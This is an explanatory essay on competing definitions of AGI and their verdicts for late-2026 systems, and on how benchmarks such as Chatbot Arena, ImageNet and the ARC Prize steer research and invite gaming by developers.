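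Fourati argues that no system is general if it fails completely at an essential ability. This standard could exclude some people. A profoundly deaf adult could score zero for auditory processing, which would make the geometric mean of their scores zero however well they did at everything else. They would also fall short of the 100% that Hendrycks and colleagues require. But a deaf person can read and sign instead, and still do their job, so a missing ability matters only to the extent that the person can't work around it.

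Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter about workarounds in machines, which they call "capability contortions". Their main example is a model that makes up for its lack of long-term memory by rereading huge amounts of text. They object that this is expensive and breaks down on work that builds up over weeks. Greg Brockman disagrees in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He considers it a detail whether memories are stored inside the model or in written notes, and says that writing things down has worked "unreasonably far".

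The sample tasks support Brockman's position. In one, the system must repeat an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, and in another it must format a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. A system with good notes could do both. If the tests measure only what a system does, a grader has no reason to mark it down for relying on notes, unless they fail on longer or less predictable work.

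The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4, with suitable software around it, to do better, especially on memory, but highly doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. Nobody can infer a score for the models of late 2026 from their other results, and how a grader treats notes could alone change the total by up to ten points.

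### The claim in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that AGI already existed under a common definition of it as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, sets out their reasoning. Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence has no sharp threshold, but that people clearly have it and pocket calculators clearly lack it. They also argue that we should judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge other people. They say that language models now perform comparably to experts, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence".

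We can accept weak evidence of a person's general intelligence because one human ability is a good guide to the others. A stranger who discusses a novel intelligently can surely also find their way home. Language models have more uneven abilities, so we can infer much less about what else a model can do from the same conversation, and asking for more evidence isn't a double standard.

In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin made the related objection that a big enough table of stored replies could hold any conversation, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He also compared judging intelligence to judging fruit in a shop. A quick look is normally enough, but not for a shopper who knows that people have been making convincing imitations. This is a good reason not to treat behaviour as proof of intelligence, but it has less force against definitions that require only performance,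 as most definitions of AGI do.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by human tasks but dismiss a requirement for physical skills as bias in favour of humans. Chen and colleagues point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Hawking's case supports their conclusion, but Story is right that they can't judge AGI by human tasks and then object when somebody else does.

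Todd reached the opposite verdict on the systems of early 2026. In Todd's view, they were worse than almost all humans at running anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They often failed at simple web navigation, learned little from experience, and could be swindled when put in charge of a vending machine. Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the systems' strengths than Todd did, so much of their disagreement is about how many exceptions "almost all" allows. In a reply to the *Nature* commentary, Marcus and two colleagues objected that high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, are not the same as real-world flexibility.

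### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people might later decide AGI had arrived with "about this model", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Huang credited Astra with the achievement.

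It was Huang's second such declaration of the year. In the first, according to TechSpot (2026), he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Nvidia made the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, and it had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Because of these interests, Huang's word adds little to the published test results, though The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) observes that the interests don't make his claim false.

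AGI Society found no definition or test in either man's statement, although The Next Web says Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". Brockman told Stratechery that AGI had turned out to be "almost this blurry thing", whereas OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise.

In April, though, Brockman had been more definite. StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* quotes him as expecting an AGI that would still be "jagged" but could do almost any intellectual task people use a computer for. This is close to a minimum rule applied to a limited set of tasks. It allows any number of superhuman abilities but very few failures on intellectual tasks done with a computer.

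Astra's published results don't yet show that it can do almost anything on a computer, because it failed more than a quarter of a computer-use test. Its score on that test, 72.6%, is well below its FrontierMath score. AGI Society also lists 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through typed commands, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of agents. These figures are shares of tasks, not percentiles, and can't be compared directly with each other. Very few people could solve any of the FrontierMath problems, while Astra's AutomationBench score might be better or worse than an office worker's.

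Models are also weak at following an employer's rules. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports a test in which models must apply long company policies while they work. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 52.3%, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 36.6%. Surge AI made the test and lists no human result alongside these scores. The scores are consistent with Epoch AI's trial, in which none of the six models met its standard for an employee.

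AGI Society's summary of what Astra had been tested on by September does not mention controlling a robot. Todd noted early in the year that models could not pilot a drone, let alone make a sandwich. Physical skills matter for Nilsson's employment test and the coffee test, but not for the many definitions that leave out physical work.

AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of several systems. Astra, for example, only formalised and checked the Navier–Stokes proof. Anyone who credits it with the discovery is describing OpenAI's whole collection of models, but most definitions of AGI apply to a single system.

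### The doubters and their standards

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do". He is probably right, though plenty of adults would also do worse than an eight-year-old at something. One such failure would disprove a claim to match people at everything, which is the claim he was answering, but not a claim to match them at most things.

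Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. By a typical-human standard this is high praise, since Goertzel is a mathematician and a veteran AI researcher, though he was speaking only of the work he had given it. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, objected that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet first. His standard is efficient learning, which Astra could fail even if it matched every human skill.

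Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google disagrees with both of them. He and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could already do things nobody had trained them to do. On this view, a system can be general even if it does tasks clumsily.

Gary Marcus complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester quotes this remark in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, but accuses Marcus of helping to write the ten-ability definition and then switching to a much harder one, the list of ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

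Marcus and Brundage made the bet at the end of 2024. If AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage will give $20,000. An ordinary person could do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Others, such as writing legal briefs without inventing cases, need a professional. Three require work worthy of a major prize, namely a Pulitzer for books, an Oscar for screenplays and a Nobel for discoveries.

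Three of the ten tasks are at this prize level, and Brundage wins the bet only if a system does eight, so the system must do at least one thing that almost no human can match. Forrester has a point about the difficulty, but Marcus and Brundage drew the list partly from an essay about matching leading humans, so they never presented all ten tasks as marks of ordinary intelligence.

The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces comments from September in which Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. That looks too severe for at least one of them, turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Astra had just done this for a very difficult proof, although the bet requires a system that can do it for proofs in general.

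### Naming the milestone instead

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks people should stop arguing about AGI and drop the term. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term gave a useful sense of direction when AI was far from all of them. Now the best systems are past some people's definitions and well short of others', so people disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

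Toner blames uneven abilities for the trouble. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. She suggests naming the particular change one expects, and gives four examples:

- AI that fully automates AI research, which could speed up progress enormously
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause huge and permanent job losses
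- AI that no longer needs people for its energy, chips or anything else
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration

Some of these are much clearer than others. Research is fully automated when no people are needed to do it, so there is no need to choose which people to compare the machine with. Todd's test for a slightly easier milestone is whether progress would slow more if a laboratory stopped using AI than if it fired its human researchers. "As adaptable as humans" is less clear because it again raises the question of which humans, and consciousness has no agreed test.

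Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI but also list similar milestones, including AI that can engineer a pandemic and AI that can run all of AI research. Specific milestones are useful to a government worried about a particular danger, but less so to someone who wants to know how broad AI's abilities have become. Todd also admits that the precise terms are a lot less catchy.

People who still use the term "AGI" can at least say which standard they mean. The verdicts below are for the best systems of late 2026.

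| Standard | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General at any level of skill (Agüera y Arcas) | Met, arguably since 2023 | Language models do many things nobody trained them to do |
| Typical person, most mental tasks | Probably met for short tasks on a computer | Strong results on unfamiliar games and office work, but no human baseline across the full range of tasks |
| Typical person, every ordinary mental task (Legg's minimal AGI) | Not met | Legg and his co-authors still report failures at basic tasks |
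| Well-educated adult, all ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not shown | GPT-5 scored 57%, and the project has published no later score |
| Median skilled adult, most mental tasks (Competent AGI) | Undecided | Models beat professionals on day-long office tasks, but "most" has no number |
| Competent professional, including projects lasting months (METR) | Not met | Models manage tasks of about a week, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee |
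| Top specialists in nearly every field | Not met | Exceptional mathematics, but weaker computer use and everyday office work |
| Human reliability, including declining what it can't do (Marcus) | Not shown | Models still guess when they don't know, and tests rarely measure how often people do |
| Learning as efficiently as people (Chollet) | Met for moves in unfamiliar games, not shown overall | Astra used about half as many actions as people, but the count leaves out its training |
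| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Not met by September | Marcus knew of no task completed, and at least one prize-level task is necessary |

Two of these verdicts could change without any new model. Grading GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on the ten abilities would require only the published task descriptions and a decision about notes. Judging whether a model is Competent AGI would require a list of tasks, skilled adults' results on each, and a number for "most". The evidence from office work suggests that the best models might already qualify if "most" meant just over half the tasks, but probably would not if it meant 95%.

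## How benchmark targets shape what researchers pursue

A definition of AGI affects which systems people build as well as what they call them, because the list of tasks it needs gives developers a target. If the list includes formatting balance sheets but not comforting a bereaved customer, companies have a reason to train their models on balance sheets, and the models will probably become better at the first task than the second.

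### From an idea to a ranking

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides a typical benchmark into four parts: a problem to learn, a standard dataset split into training and test examples, a scoring method, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, an early example, the problem is to recognise handwritten digits, and the score is the percentage of test images that a program labels correctly. Researchers who want to build machines that can see therefore end up competing to raise that percentage.

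*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking to government funders in the 1980s, who wanted to know what their grants were achieving. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored contests in speech recognition and machine translation. Every team trained on the same data, and a referee scored the results. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) recounts that researchers who had once updated their results twice a year could now check an experiment every hour.

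Rankings also began to affect careers. A reviewer who has no time to study a new method can still see whether it beats the previous best score. When scientists need a record score to publish in the best places, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods", according to a later paper by Koch and Peterson quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). This gives a young researcher whose strange idea gets a mediocre score a good reason to drop it.

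Funders sometimes choose a benchmark to steer what researchers work on. From 1993 to 1998, the US government spent more than $6.5 million on a face-recognition challenge because the Department of Defense wanted the technology and hoped to draw researchers to it.

Chess shaped research in a similar way, though no one planned it. Strong chess players seem intelligent, so in the 1960s many AI researchers treated chess as a test of machine intelligence. Programs won games by searching many moves ahead and choosing the move whose worst possible outcome was least bad. Raji and colleagues report that these methods came to dominate the field, and that researchers neglected other problems and approaches.

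### When a score becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Researchers usually quote a later wording, known as Goodhart's law, which is too strong as a general rule: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, a pupil who studies hard for a well-designed French exam learns French, and the exam remains a good measure of how well the pupil knows the language.

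A higher benchmark score may or may not measure the same ability as before, depending on how the developer raised it. A benchmark might, for example, test a system's writing by asking it for a letter of complaint.

| What the developer does | Score | The system's other writing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest optimisation: teaches it to write clearly | Rises | Improves |
| Overfitting: trains it on thousands of complaint letters | Rises | Hardly changes |
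| Gaming: enters 20 copies and reports only the best score | Rises | Doesn't change |

A team can overfit without being dishonest, by keeping whatever changes raise the score for months and not noticing that its system has become specialized in complaints. Gaming means exploiting or breaking the rules. In 2015, for example, the Chinese company Baidu tested its software on ImageNet, a large picture-recognition benchmark, more often than the rules allowed, and then advertised the result.

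The best-documented recent case is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the organisers let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models.

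To measure how much a second try helps, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was due to chance. A company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places.

With more copies, the luck grows. A margin of 20 points suggests random errors with a standard deviation of about ten. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions also differ in quality, so picking the best one is partly an honest choice. If $\sigma_A$ is the spread of true ability among the versions and $\sigma_E$ is the spread of the random errors, and both follow a bell curve, the share of the winner's lead over the average version that reflects real ability is

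$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

If the versions' real ability and their luck each have a spread of ten points, the best of 27 versions will lead the average by about 28 points, of which 14 are real and 14 are luck. A rival that entered a single version would get no such bonus.

Singh and colleagues also tested for overfitting. They trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena conversations. They compared each copy with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests, and also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects.

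| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. This is good evidence that Arena data helps a company on Arena-style tests. It is weaker evidence of overfitting, because there is little reason to expect practice at conversation to improve a model's knowledge of subjects like anatomy. Testing the models on conversations from a different source would have been a better check. The experiment also used an AI model as the judge and included only three training runs. It can't show how much any company trained on Arena data.

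Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and had complained to the organisers that its model was getting too few contests. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to read the recommendations with some care, but it almost certainly doesn't explain why two identical copies scored differently.

### Whether benchmarks narrow research

Raji and colleagues think benchmarks of "general" ability are flawed because any finite collection reflects the choices of the people who made it. They compare these benchmarks to a museum in the children's book that gave their paper its title. In the book, Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. It has a room for carrots and a room for things that tickle you, but its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

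ImageNet's makers took its categories from an existing database of English words. In one version, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and 1% from China. GLUE, a test of "general language understanding", began with about 30 tasks suggested by its makers' colleagues. The makers then removed those with awkward licences or data formats, and those on which programs already did too well. A high score shows that a system can do the tasks in the test, but researchers and companies have often claimed much more. When a Microsoft model beat the human baseline on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, the company called the result an important milestone towards general AI.

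The ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues avoids part of this criticism because its list comes from psychological theory. But a company could still work on drawing circles quickly to raise its AGI score, even though few customers need that ability.

Raji and colleagues argue from examples. Koch and colleagues measured how researchers actually used datasets, drawing on tens of thousands of papers listed on the website Papers With Code. For each area of research, they calculated a Gini coefficient, a number economists use for inequality of income. If researchers have used $n$ datasets $x_1$ to $x_n$ times, with an average of $\bar{x}$, it is

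$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

with a small correction for areas that have few datasets. A value of 0 means that researchers use every dataset equally, and 1 means that they all use the same one. By 2020 the median area had a coefficient of 0.60. An area would reach that figure if it had five datasets and researchers used them 58, 20, 11, 6 and 5 times. After adjusting for the size and age of each area, the researchers estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 since 2015, though the trend was weaker in research on language.

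In more than half of the areas within computer vision, at least 72% of the papers that used a dataset used one made for a different task. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions, mostly Western and well funded, accounted for more than half of the 43,140 dataset uses in one part of the study.

These figures show concentration, but not that it did any harm. Researchers need some shared datasets to compare results, and only a few organisations can afford to build large ones. Koch and colleagues suspect that the institutions behind popular datasets shape the whole field's agenda, but say that proving this is beyond their study's scope. The figures also predate today's language models, which developers test on hundreds of benchmarks.

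*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* reports a more direct claim of harm, made by Koch and Peterson. Several approaches to machine learning, such as Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson blame this partly on benchmarks that suited deep learning because its scores rise reliably with more data and computing power. The obvious alternative explanation is that deep learning worked better.

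Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), sees the same events as the great success of benchmarks. He recalls that many researchers looked down on deep learning until striking results on ImageNet, a test they all understood, changed their minds. He thinks the change might have taken many more years without such tests. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also describes benchmarks as central to deep learning's progress, and even Raji and colleagues accept that the deep learning movement would not have been possible without ImageNet.

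Both sides may be right. A shared test can help a good idea overcome prejudice and then deprive later ideas of support. We don't know whether the field lost more than it gained, because nobody tested what the abandoned methods could have done with the same money and attention.

*Position*, a May 2026 position paper, proposes that researchers judge work mainly by its ideas and design experiments to test each idea. It cites evidence that the choice of test set often decides which model looks best, and that random variation between training runs can exceed the reported improvement. Those are good reasons to distrust a lead of half a percentage point. But before ImageNet, many researchers who judged deep learning by its ideas were wrong about it.

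### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize is an unusually deliberate attempt to steer research with a benchmark. It began with Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. He published a set of puzzles to measure intelligence in this sense, and his foundation now pays people to solve newer versions of them. ARC Prize says the extra prizes it awards midway through the contest are meant to get people to try new ideas and "create incentives to push those ideas further".

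In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two guesses, and a guess counts only if every cell is right. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a study with human volunteers showed that people can solve all the puzzles without training.

The 2026 rules, set out in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, guard against several of the problems above:

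- Entrants' programs run without internet access and on limited hardware, so a team can't win just by renting more computers or calling a large company's model.
- The leaderboard during the contest uses one set of hidden puzzles, and the final ranking uses another. A team that has tuned its program to the leaderboard gains little.
- Winners must publish their code, so that others can build on it.

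Results improved enormously in a year.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning score on ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | 91% |
| Teams | 1,455 | 8,466 |
| Entries | 15,154 | 98,208 |
| Papers submitted | 90 | 708 |

The 2026 figures Faisal reports also include the new ARC-AGI-3 contest, so the growth in teams and entries did not all come from one puzzle set. Four teams passed the 85% target on ARC-AGI-2 and shared a $150,000 bonus. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, earned about $450,000 in total.

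The prize clearly attracted people, and some of them did work they would otherwise have had little reason to do. The contest was about reasoning, but its hardware limit made it partly about compression too. Frieder describes an entry that scored 87% on the public leaderboard with a freely available language model of 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, such a model fills 352 gigabytes, but the four graphics chips that the contest allowed hold only 96 gigabytes in total. The team removed parts of the model and stored much of the rest at three bits per parameter. At that precision, the whole model would fill about 66 gigabytes.

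But the contest did not produce the language model itself. Freely available models improved a great deal between the two contests, so a team that only replaced last year's model with this year's would probably have scored higher. The published results don't separate this effect from that of the entrants' own ideas.

The entrants' ideas were also less dramatic than the jump from 24% to 91% suggests. Frieder concludes that there was "no silver bullet", only many complementary design and training choices. The prize has encouraged some more unusual work, though. In 2025 ARC Prize gave its $50,000 top paper award to a study of reasoning with very small neural networks. A year later a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 36% on the public leaderboard. That score is not strictly comparable with the previous year's winning 24%, which came from the private puzzles, but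 it is impressive for a model over 2,000 times smaller than Frieder's.

Programs built to solve puzzles may not be useful for much else. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a solver from the company Poetiq that has a language model write a program for each puzzle, run it and fix the mistakes. When an observer objected that the method might not transfer to real work, Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the system behind it was general. The objection is serious under Chollet's own definition of intelligence, because the designers supplied part of the skill.

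When AI beats one of its benchmarks, the foundation makes a new one. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing ideas. Chollet has said that we will have AGI when nobody can make tests that are easy for people and impossible for AI. Under this typical-human standard, each new version directs research toward whatever ordinary people still do better than machines. An expert standard such as GDPval instead directs research toward professional work, where a small improvement may be worth far more money and researchers can leave an odd weakness unfixed if no client notices it.

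### Replacing workers or helping them

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson objects to both kinds of target. In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, he argues that aiming for machines that match people leads to machines that replace them. A worker whom a machine can replace loses bargaining power, and the gains go to the machine's owner. If the machine does something the worker can't, such as spotting a hairline fracture on an X-ray, the worker becomes more valuable and can share in the gains. He calls replacement a trap because people who lose their economic power also lose the political power to change course.

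Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, business leaders and governments all have too strong an incentive to replace workers. Researchers find a human-like machine an inspiring goal, managers find it easiest to picture a machine in an existing job, and the United States taxes wages more than income from capital.

GDPval is a good example of what worries him, because it never lets the model and the expert work together. Such a test can rank products in the wrong order for an employer who wants to keep the expert, since the model that scores highest alone may not be the one that helps the expert most.

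| | AI alone | Expert with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Product A | 65 | 90 |
| Product B | 74 | 78 |

Product A might explain its reasoning and point out doubtful figures, while Product B writes a polished document that is hard to check. A benchmark that tests the AI alone puts B first, and a company that wants to top the ranking will copy B.

A benchmark could plausibly do harm this way, but there is little evidence that it happens. Brynjolfsson argues from economic theory and history, and doesn't compare companies that pursued different benchmarks. The same model can also be used to assist workers or replace them. A law firm can use a contract-drafting system to give its lawyers more time with clients or to dismiss half its lawyers, and its choice will depend much more on costs and demand than on how the developer tested the system.

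A superhuman target would not necessarily protect workers either. Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, but accountants kept their jobs because arithmetic was only part of the work. A machine that was superhuman at every part of accountancy would replace them more completely than one that only matched them. The danger to a job depends mainly on how much of it a machine can do, so the range of tasks a target covers matters more than the level of performance it requires.

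### Aiming only at what people already do

Another of Brynjolfsson's arguments concerns progress more than fairness. He imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and free clay pots, but no vaccines. Most of the improvement in life since then comes from things nobody could do at the time.

Goldfeder and colleagues make the same complaint about AI research, so their Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence includes useful tasks beyond human ability. They say human scores may be a helpful reference early on, but a system that learns by playing against itself or exploring a simulation can exceed human performance without imitating anyone. Researchers who concentrate on "human-level" scores may then test only tasks people happen to do.

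Goldfeder and colleagues' best example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, something no person can do by looking at the formula. But AlphaFold is also evidence against their complaint. Google DeepMind built it while Legg was defending the typical-human standard, so a human-relative definition of AGI evidently didn't stop the company from working on something else. Goldfeder and colleagues offer no example of a useful project that researchers abandoned because it wasn't humanlike enough.

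Goldfeder and colleagues also worry that nearly everyone now builds the same kind of system, a language model that predicts the next piece of text, and that this slows progress by leaving other designs unexplored. They may be right, but human targets are probably not the cause. Companies build language models because these models work and sell. Goldfeder and colleagues would like to see more designs that learn an internal model of the world, an approach LeCun has promoted for years.

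They do not object to targets as such. They write that being able to measure progress precisely is one of the strongest causes of progress, which is the usual defence of benchmarks.

### AGI as a shared goal

A broader criticism applies to AGI under any definition. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

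| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word and assume they share a goal |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can test |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Political and ethical choices pass as technical ones |
| Goal lottery | Luck or money, not merit, decides which goals researchers adopt |
| Generality debt | "It will be general" becomes an excuse to put off hard decisions |
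| Normalized exclusion | Most affected people and other disciplines have no say |

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which contains a hidden choice of values. A system could meet this definition without being any use to someone caring for an elderly parent at home, because nobody pays for that work. Counting only paid work may be sensible for forecasting the economy, but it is not a purely technical decision. Neither is deciding how much weight to give each mental ability in a test, or whether to compare a system with a typical adult or a surgeon.

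The claim that pursuing AGI narrows the field is harder to establish. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that current work on AGI needs enormous computing power, which few universities can afford, so a handful of companies set the direction. But those companies would want large models even if nobody had coined the term, because customers pay for them. The history of chess and ImageNet suggests that the other traps also predate the current enthusiasm for AGI. Showing that AGI makes them worse would require comparing research that pursues it with similar research that doesn't, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues rely on examples and earlier critics.

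They concede that they can't rule out AGI remaining a good goal with a better definition, and they credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding some of the traps by openly stating disagreements and risks. But they argue that people want AGI because they want one big goal for the whole field, whereas research does better with many specific goals. They also think the word now carries too much excitement for even a careful definition to contain.

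The advice to be specific is sound and resembles Toner's proposal to name particular milestones. But for researchers who insist on a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is much vaguer than any definition of AGI in common use, since a weapons designer and a nurse could both accept it.

They also doubt that the benefits of the ARC Prize outweigh the harm of another race for the top score, sped up by press coverage. The rise from 24% to 91% doesn't show whether they are right, because a successful incentive and a successful race would both produce it.

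### A definition with money attached

The definition of AGI can shift considerably when it has to serve a business purpose, as the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but OpenAI stated publicly that those rights did not extend to AGI. Declaring AGI would therefore have cost Microsoft a great deal, and the two companies had opposing financial interests in whether a system counted as AGI.

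Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports that the companies agreed in 2023 to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This definition differs greatly from the charter's wording about outperforming humans, and it specifies no reference class, task set or human baseline. Its one great advantage is that profits can be estimated with established accounting methods. But a narrow system could meet the threshold if it sold extremely well, and a system that matched every expert might miss it if competition kept prices down.

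OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025. Under the terms announced then, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. A panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but its members would still need to choose a standard for AGI, and very large payments would depend on their choice.

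### Targets beyond human ability

A target that no human can reach avoids the question of which humans to compare AI with, but researchers can still come to value the score more than what it measures. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, criticized AI companies for using famous unsolved problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao and others, 2026), accepts that AI can now solve major problems. It argues that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want, and that the companies' race is harming mathematics.

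For centuries, solving famous problems was a good proxy for advancing mathematical understanding. A mathematician who solved one had usually found a new way to think about it that others could learn and use elsewhere. If a machine produces a correct proof that nobody can follow, the problem is solved, but mathematicians may understand little more than before. This closely fits Goodhart's original observation, because solutions and understanding went together only as long as people needed the understanding to find the solutions.

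The medallists speak with authority about what their field values, but their declaration does not measure harm. An AI proof has some value even if it is hard to read. Mathematicians learn from it which answer is true, so they don't waste years trying to prove the opposite, and they can study the proof and look for a simpler one.

A dispute that began in November 2026 concerns a measure with no human comparison at all. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the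 word that actually came next, the perplexity over $N$ words is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Researchers can calculate perplexity without recruiting volunteers or deciding who counts as skilled.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful results. A company at the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and spend the money on rewarding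 it for writing working software. The model could become a much better programmer while its perplexity hardly changed.
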